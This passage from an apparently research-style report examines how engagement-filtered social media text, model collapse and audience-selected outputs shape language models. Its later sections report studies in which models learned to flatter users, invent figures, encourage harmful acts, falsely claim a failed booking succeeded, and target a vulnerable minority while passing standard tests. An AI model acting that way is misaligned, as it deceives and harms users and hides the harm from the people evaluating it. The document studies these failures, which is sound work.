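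The largest recent experiment is Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In summer 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. A smaller group installed an extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed, for a total of 268,532 posts per feed.

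| Kind of post | Chronological | Ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, but conservative posts gained more from the ranking. In absolute terms, entertainment gained the most.

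Switching from the chronological to the ranked feed also made users' opinions on policy priorities and current news more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, and neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other).

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Those who switched to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may have differed in ways the researchers didn't measure.

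Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts with partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in X's ranked feed, and this changed how people felt about the opposing party. Moving such posts can therefore affect polarisation even where switching the whole ranking on or off doesn't.

### Null and contrary results

Studies of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, published in 2023, found that replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on users' political attitudes or polarisation, although people used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content. Another 2023 study from the same election period found that showing Facebook users less content from like-minded sources also had no measurable effect on their attitudes.

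These null results concern ranking's effect on readers. Ranking can change the traits of the text people see without changing their minds, and a developer who collects that text gets the changed mixture either way. The results are a good reason not to assume that a model will react to a feed as a person does, or that findings about one are evidence about the other.

*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of news on Twitter/X, conflicts more directly with the results on partisanship. It reports that the ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one, but that this news was less extreme, slightly more reliable, and less closely aligned with users' own politics. The drop in quantity matches the other two audits. The results on extremity may differ because this audit covered only news, while Milli and colleagues asked about every political tweet, including those by activists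 and ordinary users. Ranking could easily favour both moderate news articles and angry commentators.

Simulations also give mixed results on how much ranking raises engagement. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a simulated switch to a chronological feed lowered engagement by 1.5 retweets per user on average, but raised it in about a third of the months. The switch also spread retweets more evenly across the accounts that people already followed. If that is right, a popularity threshold selects from a narrower group of authors on a ranked platform than on a chronological one, whatever those authors write about.

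### From feeds to training text

A training filter doesn't ask how one reader would react to a post. It uses the total

R(x) = V(x) · r(x)

where V(x) is the number of people who saw post x and r(x) is the average number of reactions per viewer. A trait can become more common in the selected text because large accounts have it, because the ranking shows it to more people, or because readers react to it more. An audit measures the second of these for particular users, and partly the third, since the ranking relies on predicted reactions. It holds the first roughly constant, whereas the filter lets it vary freely.

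In the audit by Milli and colleagues, authors in the ranked feed had a median of about 93,000 followers, compared with about 140,000 in the chronological feed. A filter on total reactions instead favours large accounts, so news posts that the ranking keeps out of most feeds could still end up in the training text.

The groups of posts compared in the audits also differ less in engagement than the training sets do. Gauthier and colleagues found that posts had a median of 933 likes in ranked feeds and 40 in chronological ones. More than half of the ranked posts would pass the experiment's threshold of 500 on likes alone. Some of the chronological posts would pass too, since a quarter of them had over 342 likes. Across the whole platform, only 2.84% of posts pass and 43% have no reactions. Chronological feeds contain many relatively popular posts because people tend to follow popular accounts.

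These like counts somewhat exaggerate the effect of ranking. In the earlier audit, the median ranked tweet was 15 hours old and the median chronological tweet was 1.5 hours old, so the ranked tweets had ten times as long to collect likes.

The two procedures also weigh reactions differently. X's ranking counts a predicted reply ten times as much as a like, while the experiment counts all reactions equally. On the average post in X's ranked feeds, likes made up 84% of all likes, reposts and comments, so the popularity threshold is mostly a threshold on likes. Angry replies therefore probably push few posts over it directly. They can still do so indirectly if X shows a post to more people because it predicts replies, and some of those people like it.

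On the other hand, the threshold, unlike the ranking, gives no negative weight to blocks, mutes or reports. A post that drew many of them fails only if they kept it from reaching enough other readers. The amplification figures from audits could therefore be too high or too low for a training filter, and the only way to find out is to measure the selected text.

### The tone of the two training sets

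Xing and colleagues made that measurement with the classifiers mentioned in the first section, which also scored toxicity. The averages were:

| Trait | Long-unpopular set | Popular-short set |
|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| Anger | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| Toxicity | 0.031 | 0.052 |

All three are higher in the popular-short set, as the audits would suggest. The effect size for anger, 0.24, is close to the difference of about 0.2 between individual tweets in the audit by Milli and colleagues. The match is probably a coincidence, because one comparison uses classifier scores and the other human ratings, and the training sets differ in length as well as popularity. Very short posts may be easier for a classifier to label as negative than long ones full of links and account names.

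The absolute levels of negativity and anger are low. If the classifiers mostly give scores near 0 or 1, about one in six popular short posts is negative and one in sixty is angry. Readers in the audit saw anger in a quarter of ranked tweets, but they counted even slight anger and could see images and quoted tweets.

Xing and colleagues treat tone as a possible mediator of the harm, not a proven cause. They cite the audit by Milli and colleagues to explain why they tested the models' personality, and tone also seems most likely to matter in those tests.

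Tone is a less convincing explanation for the other kinds of harm. Pretraining on far more abusive text from 4chan hardly changed a model's general ability, though the model also learned from clean text. Llama's willingness to help with harmful requests depended mainly on the length of the tweets. One angry post in sixty also seems unlikely to make a model stop writing out its reasoning.

A researcher could separate the effects of popularity and tone by training four copies of a model, one each on popular neutral, popular negative, unpopular neutral and unpopular negative posts, using the classifiers to score tone and keeping the posts similar in length. The public dataset behind the experiment should contain about 2.5 million posts with more than 500 reactions, so the popular sets would be easy to fill. If popular neutral posts lowered reasoning as much as popular negative ones, the damage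 would have to come from something other than negative tone that popular posts share, such as their subjects or the way they are written.

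## Does repeated training on model-written text add to the damage?

Nobody appears to have tested whether repeated training on model-written text adds to the damage from popular posts. It can do damage by itself, mostly by making rare kinds of text disappear. Developers can avoid the worst of this damage by keeping the original human text in the training data, so an update that uses only recent posts is less protected.

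Models now write some of the posts on social media, and those posts can become training data for later models. Repeated training on model-written text can make models less varied and less accurate, which researchers call model collapse. Model collapse is unlikely to explain the harm in the tweet experiment, because those posts date from 2021 to 2023 and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022.

### How rare text disappears

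Suppose that 1% of the posts on a platform are about beekeeping. A developer trains a model on 100 posts, and the model learns the proportions in its sample perfectly. The chance that the sample contains no posts about beekeeping is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If the first sample contains no posts about beekeeping, the model never writes about it. The next model trains on 100 posts by the first one, so it can't learn about the topic either, and neither can any later model. If the first sample does contain a post about beekeeping, the topic can still be lost in the next round, with a similar probability. The chance that it has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and to over 80% after ten.

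The topic's share can also grow by chance. A sample might contain three such posts, and the next sample would then come from a model with a share of 3%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the share stays at 1% in every generation. The topic still tends to die out, because its share cannot recover once it reaches zero. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that in this simple setting a type of text with share q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q, which is 99% here. In the other 1% of cases, every post is eventually about beekeeping.

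Larger samples slow the process. A sample of 10,000 posts would contain about 100 on beekeeping, with a negligible chance of containing none. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) reports that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original corpus.

Real models add other errors. A model may be too simple for the data. For example, a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks gives too much probability to the gap between them. The training procedure may also fail to find the best version of the model. Each generation then trains on its predecessor's errors as if they were real data, so the errors can build up. Developers also often set models to favour more likely words when generating text, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that strict settings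 of this kind directly remove rare cases from the generated text.

### Replacing old data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They split Wikipedia articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens for each, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, and so on for nine generations.

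The researchers measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real articles lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse but still learned part of the task. The paper gives the drop in performance ambiguously, as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real data in every generation, the drop was minor.

The damage is clearer in the generated text. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model wrote a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the models worse, roughly doubling their perplexity. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, so some of the lost variety probably came from this method rather than the limited sample.

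In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that new data on the web usually join the old data instead of replacing them. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new dataset of the same size. In one version, the researchers replaced the previous data with this new dataset, and in the other they kept the previous data and added the new dataset. The table shows the loss on test stories, where lower is better.

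| Model | First generation | Fourth, data added | Fourth, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Same, favouring likely words | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Adding data prevented the decline in every case. The larger amount of text only partly explains this, since the GPT-2 model's loss still rose to 2.18 when the researchers replaced the old data with four times as much new text.

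The slight improvement over the first generation may just come from longer training, since the fourth model went through four times as much text. TinyStories is also an easy case because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its stories for a kindergarten reading level, so the stories contain fewer rare words and subjects than ordinary web text.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a result for linear models, which fit a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The test error after n generations is

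c·n if new data replace the old
c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if they are added

where c depends on the noise and the amount of data. After ten generations that makes 10c with replacement and 1.55c with addition, and the second figure never exceeds 1.64c. When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total at the time the i-th model trains on it, so each new batch of errors has less influence than the last.

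Rare cases can disappear even when the average error is limited. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained image models on photographs of faces. With accumulated data, the models still generated the main differences between faces, such as gender, but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

### Where the dispute stands

Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare cases. In one earlier experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One research group counted this as collapse and another did not.

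Schaeffer and colleagues argue that pretraining on web text won't make models useless, because real data stay available and filtering keeps improving. They calculate that, in the simplest mathematical model, total collapse would take trillions of generations with the amount of text that exists. They do expect models to lose some rare data, but say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

Other researchers are less reassured. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) cite analyses of regression in which even a small, constant share of synthetic data does harm that persists as the dataset grows. They also object that Gerstgrasser and colleagues relied on simplified linear models. That objection is fair for the proof but not for the experiments, though the largest language model tested was tiny by current standards. Another review, *Recursive Self-Improvement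 in AI* (2026), calls whether such loops improve or degrade a model "the field's most contested empirical question".

Nakamura and colleagues (2026) conducted the study closest to this report's subject, repeatedly continuing the pretraining of language models on model-written text. According to the survey by Yang and colleagues, the models were larger than toy size, and simple self-training improved neither their loss nor their performance on other tasks. This is evidence against expecting such training to improve models, but the reported lack of improvement is less severe than a collapse.

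A model can also lose variety without reasoning worse. The same survey describes two studies in which variety fell after models were retrained on self-generated text. In one, the logical statements they produced were more often correct. In the other, the models improved at mathematics and coding but did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. So even if repeated training narrowed what a model writes, it might not cause the skipped reasoning seen in Llama after training on popular tweets.

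The reassuring results apply mainly to pretraining, where old data remain in the mixture. Continued training on recent posts alone is closer to replacing the old data, although the model starts with what it learned from them. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a theoretical study in which each model starts from its predecessor's parameters. This setup can avoid collapse if the first model is good enough and enough real data remain. They consider it unrealistic for pretraining frontier models, but it resembles a series of updates to the same model.

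### Repeated training on tweets

Kovač, Perez and colleagues asked in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* whether the kind of human text makes a difference. They used general tweets, tweets by US senators, two collections of Reddit posts, and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The general tweets came from the same public dataset as those in the tweet experiment, but the researchers kept only English posts of 20 to 200 tokens from before June 2020, when GPT-3 came out.

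They first trained a model on 8,000 human texts and had it write new ones. In each later generation, they trained a fresh base model, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 4,000 texts from a growing pool. They then added another 4,000 texts to the pool, with a share r from the new model and the rest from people. After 20 generations, they measured how varied the model's texts were and had a larger model score their quality.

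For general tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when r was 1/16, fell noticeably at 1/8 and further at 1/4, and fell no further once r reached 1/2. General tweets and one of the Reddit collections were the most sensitive to model-written text, while the senators' tweets and the other Reddit collection lost little.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the collections into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran the loop on each, once with r at 1/8 and once at 1/4. Across all of these runs, the following properties of the human text predicted the losses:

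| Property of the human text | Loss of quality | Loss of variety |
|---|---|---|
| More varied wording | Larger | Larger |
| Topics cluster around one centre | Larger | Larger |
| Higher quality | Smaller | Smaller |
| More varied topics | Smaller | No clear effect |
| More positive tone | Smaller | No clear effect |
| Longer texts | Larger | No clear effect |

These are correlations, and they give no clear prediction for popular short tweets. Such tweets might lose less quality because they are short, but more because their tone is negative. The effect of length may also reflect differences between platforms, since its direction depended on r when only tweets were compared. The researchers ran a more direct test only for quality, by sorting the texts into quality levels. Better tweets lost a smaller percentage of their quality over the generations, but there was no strong difference for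 Reddit posts.

When researchers trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, the properties of one source rarely affected what the models wrote in the style of another. Only three of the 21 significant relationships linked different sources. This fits the pretraining evidence that a model can keep good and bad text apart if it trains on both.

The shift towards politically neutral tweets, mentioned in the section on values, also depended on the starting text. Strongly partisan collections became more moderate, but moderately left-wing ones came to lean further left and moderately right-wing ones turned to the left. An experiment with only one kind of text could therefore have suggested that such training strengthens political bias or that it weakens it, depending on the text chosen.

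These results come from small models. The researchers generated the text with a setting that excludes unlikely words, which may have narrowed the text further. They measured only the posts that the models wrote and did not test whether the models could still reason.

### How much of social media is model-written?

Researchers have no settled figure for how much of the text on social platforms comes from models. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that ChatGPT alone produced about one word for every thousand that people produced each day. This estimate is a poor guide to social media because it includes private conversations with ChatGPT, leaves out every other model, and is almost three years old.

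Detecting model-written text is a large part of the problem. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) collected replies to political posts on X and had Qwen3 8B write replies to the same posts, both before and after training on real replies. They then tested how well classifiers could tell whether a reply came from a human, the original model or the trained model. The best classifiers scored about 0.70 for English and 0.73 for German, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.33. The trained model's replies were harder to distinguish from human ones than the original model's were.

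Even a fairly good detector can produce a misleading estimate. Suppose that it catches 80% of model-written posts but also flags 10% of human ones. If models write 5% of all posts, it will flag

0.8 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 13.5%

which is nearly three times the true share. A researcher can correct for this if the two error rates are known, but they change with the model, the language and the length of the post. In the experiments on general tweets, the difference between 5% and 13.5% was roughly the difference between almost no decline and a noticeable one.

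### How collapse differs from engagement selection

Model collapse can happen without any selection. Even when every model copies its training data as faithfully as its sample allows, rare types of text disappear by chance, which narrows the range. Engagement selection shifts the mixture towards whatever people react to, and it does so in a single round, even if none of the text is model-written. Collecting more posts slows collapse but does not correct a biased selection rule.

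Engagement selection and repeated training on model-written text could still make each other worse. Suppose that careful explanations make up 1% of posts and pass a popularity threshold half as often as posts in general. Their share falls to 0.5% in the selected text, and the chance that a sample of 100 posts contains none of them rises from 37% to 61%. If they passed twice as often as posts in general, their share would rise to 2% and the chance would fall to 13%, so selection can also protect a rare type of text if people like it.

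A filter can speed up collapse even if it treats all topics equally, because it leaves less text. In a million tweets, a topic that appears in one of every 10,000 occurs about 100 times. If the topic were as popular as any other, only about three of those tweets would have more than 500 reactions. By the rule that Suresh and colleagues found for words, a model trained repeatedly on the popular tweets would forget the topic about 35 times sooner. A developer could avoid this by collecting a larger number of popular tweets.

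This is only arithmetic, and no experiment appears to have combined the two. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering to future work, and Kovač and colleagues list the lack of human choice as a limitation of their study. On a real platform, people also influence which model-written posts spread. *Technohybridism* (2026) distinguishes this social loop from the closed loop in which one model's output is used directly to train the next.

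A direct test would start with popular tweets and random tweets by people. A researcher would train one copy of a model on each set, and two more copies on versions that models had rewritten over several generations. Let D be the drop in a reasoning score compared with the copy trained on random human tweets. The extra harm from combining the two is then

D(popular, model-written) − D(popular, human) − D(random, model-written)

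If this is zero, the two kinds of damage simply add up. If it is positive, each makes the other worse, and if it is negative, they overlap. The researcher would also need to measure variety, since a model could write a narrower range of posts without reasoning worse. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, propose a measure that needs only a model's outputs. It turns each text into a list of numbers and calculates how much of the available space the lists fill, correcting for the number of texts.

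## What happens when audiences choose which model outputs are trained on?

A model trained on the outputs people pick produces more of what they tend to pick, and repeating the process compounds the change. When Meta trained a chatbot partly on users' heart reactions, the chatbot received more hearts but scored lower on helpfulness. An update trained partly on users' ratings made ChatGPT flatter people, and OpenAI withdrew it. In experiments with simulated audiences, models also learned to invent numbers and manipulate users, though not in every setting.

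### How selection compounds

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a loop in which a model produces K candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains only on the picks. The person picks candidate x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x_1) + … + e^r(x_K))

where the reward r(x) expresses how much people like x. As K grows, the next model approaches

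p_next(x) = p(x)·e^r(x) / Z

where Z is the average of e^r over the current model's outputs. This is the reward formula from the first section with τ = 1. It assumes that Z is finite and that the model can represent any distribution and learns the picks perfectly. If people's tastes stay the same, t rounds multiply p(x) by e^(t·r(x)), which is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward t times as strong.

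As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 10% of a model's posts are hostile and that e^r is twice as high for them as for other posts. Given one post of each kind, people would pick the hostile one two times out of three. The odds of a hostile post then double in every round:

| Round | Share of hostile posts |
|---|---|
| Start | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
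| 10 | 99% |

The share of hostile posts rises more slowly when people choose from fewer candidates. If they choose from four posts, the first round raises the share to only 15%, because about two-thirds of the sets contain no hostile post. If they choose from two, it rises to 13%. Choosing one of K posts can make a trait at most K times as common in one round.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that always picking the highest-scoring of N candidates changes the probability of an output x from p(x) to p(x)·N·U(x)^(N−1), where U(x) is the share of the model's outputs that score no higher than x.

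They also give a condition for when a trait spreads under the exponential formula. If a share q of outputs has the trait, that share changes by

q(1 − q)·(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ is the average of e^r among outputs with the trait and m₀ the average among the rest. In the example above, this gives 0.1 × 0.9 × (2 − 1) / 1.1, or about 8 percentage points. The factor q(1 − q) means that a trait hardly spreads if the model almost never shows it.

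A trait can spread even if people usually dislike it, because e^r gives so much weight to the most popular outputs. Suppose ordinary posts have a reward of 0, while nine in ten hostile posts have a reward of −1 and the tenth has a reward of 4. Hostile posts then have a lower average reward (−0.5) than ordinary posts, but their average e^r is about 5.8, compared with 1 for ordinary posts, so hostility spreads.

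A trait can also spread without people caring about it. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image model repeatedly on its own pictures of ten kinds of object, using a classifier's confidence to choose which pictures to train on. The rule didn't favour any kind of object, but the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others, so the mix became increasingly uneven. These experiments used images and artificial data, not text.

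### What fresh data can do

Adding unselected human posts in every round slows the change, because they keep bringing in the original 10% of hostile posts. If fresh posts make up a share f of the training data, the share of hostile posts s becomes

f·10% + (1 − f)·2s/(1 + s)

in the next round.

| Fresh posts in each round | Hostile after three rounds | Hostile in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 100% |
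| 10% | 40% | 82% |
| 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% | 11% |

In the Wikipedia experiment described in the previous section, keeping 10% of the real data prevented most of the damage from model collapse. Doing the same in this example barely helps, because each round of selection pushes in the same direction. The fresh posts also must not be selected for popularity, since popular human posts could add to the same bias.

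Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can drift from the fresh data, but only if picked outputs make up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates in each choice. With four candidates, that is less than a quarter. The loop can stay stable with a larger share, as it did in their image experiments when a third of the data was picked.

Two later papers relax the assumption that people pick honestly and have fixed tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data could not protect an image model from malicious picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses a loop in which people's preferences change along with the model. Preferences can drift and outputs can lose variety there, although well-chosen reference data can steer the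 end result.

### Competing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a single round of such training on text. They used two chat models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, in three settings:

- In sales, the model wrote a pitch from an Amazon product description.
- In elections, it wrote a campaign speech from a real candidate's biography.
- On social media, it wrote a post from a news article, aiming for as many likes as possible.

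In each setting, the researchers instructed the model to stay faithful to its source. They used 1,024 sources per setting for training and another 1,024 for testing.

For each training source, the model wrote two drafts, reasoning before each one. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, based on short character biographies, who each commented on the drafts and chose one. The first training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the draft that the majority preferred. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience members' comments.

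The table gives each model's win rate against its original version, followed by the percentage of its texts that GPT-4o flagged for each kind of harm.

| | Qwen, original | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, feedback | Llama, original | Llama, rejection | Llama, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50 | 50.1 | 50.5 | 50 | 56.3 | 55.9 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
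| Elections: win rate | 50 | 52.4 | 53.0 | 50 | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 24.5 | 25.0 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Social media: win rate | 50 | 55.4 | 57.5 | 50 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 6.6 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging harm | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

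The paper's most striking claim is that a 7.5% gain in engagement on social media came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour. These figures come from Qwen with text feedback. The gain means that Qwen won 57.5% of comparisons instead of 50%, not that its posts received 7.5% more likes. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts (from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024), too large a rise to be due to the choice of articles. Promotion of harmful behaviour rose from 1.60% to 1.86%, a difference of about three posts, which could easily be chance.

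Llama's social media posts became more popular too, but their disinformation fell by 15% with rejection fine-tuning and 29% with text feedback. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% with rejection fine-tuning, although its pitches were no more successful than before. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains with harms from different runs. For example, the 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback.

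GPT-4o counted a text as disinformation only if it contained numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source, so a false claim without a number would pass. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote that 80 people had died. When people labelled 20 examples of each type of harm, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for every type except encouraging harm, where they agreed on 16.

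El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models again became more successful. On average, populist language rose by 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harm fell by 6%. On social media, disinformation rose by 77% for Qwen with text feedback but fell in the other three cases.

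Selection may not explain all of Qwen's rise in disinformation. Picking one of two drafts can at most double the share of any trait, but disinformation rose 2.4-fold with rejection fine-tuning and 2.9-fold with text feedback. The excess is small enough to be due to chance. It could also come from the training itself or, with text feedback, from learning GPT-4o-mini's comments. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals but not with a copy trained on randomly picked drafts, which would have shown how much the audience's choices mattered.

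### How well simulated audiences predict real people

A test with real people gave some support to the sales results. El and Zou showed 38 people pairs of pitches, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. The p-value of 0.00016 is probably too low, because each person made many choices and the calculation treats them as independent. El and Zou ran no such test for elections or social media, where real readers might notice invented facts and count them against a message.

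Language models that simulate readers can be poor at predicting what real readers do. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used 2,892 pairs of headlines from randomised tests on the news site Upworthy. When they asked Qwen3 8B which headline it would click, it picked the more popular one 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. It favoured headlines with questions, although questions lowered clicks. Claude Opus 5.5 was right 72.1% of the time.

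After training on click records, the same Qwen model was right 86.5% of the time. A company with such records could therefore build a much better simulated audience than El and Zou had. Training a model on the outputs that audience chose would be more likely to increase real clicks, along with any harmful traits that attract clicks.

### What real users reward

Meta trained a chatbot on its users' reactions, as described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained a small model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, which only about 0.1% of answers did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was then trained on the best of the answers it wrote, four at a time. The training also rewarded helpfulness and safety. The researchers tested three versions on randomly assigned users, with at least a million prompts per version.

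| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | — | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | — | −4% | −16% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes ended conversations for no reason. The model had learned to say goodbye because users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions and became more cheerful in tone. Safety scores also fell, partly because users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right.

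This is some of the best evidence on the question because real users supplied the reactions and the comparison was randomised. The effect on hearts was small in absolute terms, about 28 more per 100,000 answers. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on human ratings, so the lower score doesn't show that the chatbot reasoned worse.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a better-known case but harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

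The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, but it called this explanation an "early assessment". The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The case makes it plausible that user ratings increased sycophancy, but doesn't show how much of the increase they caused.

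OpenAI's tests before release didn't prevent the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user feedback, which is a poor way to detect problems in a model that has learned to please people.

Later evidence suggests that users can approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's moral judgement, or lead the user to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential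 for any of these harms received more thumbs-ups than average.

Training on those ratings alone would probably make such conversations more common, according to Shapira and colleagues' formula. The study didn't test this, and the approval may partly reflect topics such as relationships. It also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred more disempowering ones, so adding a general safety reward may not be enough to prevent the problem.

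### Manipulating the users who reward it

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when a model can gain approval by harming users. They repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B to make answers more likely if they got a thumbs-up from a simulated user and less likely if they got a thumbs-down. Other language models played the users.

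| Setting | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem | To encourage drug use, violence or theft if the user wanted approval for it |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | To leave out the dangers and encourage the action |
| Political questions | To agree strongly with the user, however extreme the view |

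The model began with safety training and behaved well almost all the time in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters.

In another version of the conversations about personal problems, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. An average over all users can therefore hide serious harm to a few.

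Adding safety examples improved the model's scores on standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

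These results show what a model can learn from bad incentives, but they don't measure how often real users create those incentives. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and they describe some of the settings as unrealistic. Running the same experiment on real people with addictions would be unethical. Still, the Claude conversations suggest that some real users approve of harmful answers, and the experiment with 2% of users suggests that a few may be enough for a model to learn to give them.

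### Why this can be stronger than filtering human posts

Picking one of four candidate outputs can make a trait at most four times as common in a single round, whereas keeping only human tweets with more than 500 reactions can make it up to 35 times as common. But audiences can pick again from the outputs of the model trained on their picks, so three rounds can make a trait up to 64 times as common, while filtering the same tweets again by the same threshold has no further effect.

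Picking among a model's own outputs can also favour text that nobody has posted, such as a more engaging version of a false story. The formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so it can't produce text that the first model could never write, but this excludes very little because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. Training on one successful post also makes similar posts more likely, including ones that nobody has seen.

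The advertising industry already trains models in this way. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (2025) sets the training objective as the average of

click rate of the model's ad − click rate of the human-written ad

so the model gains most from ads that people click more than anything the merchant wrote. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training on past ads' performance raised click rates in a large live test on Facebook. More clicks need not mean more deception, since a clearer description of a product can also attract buyers.

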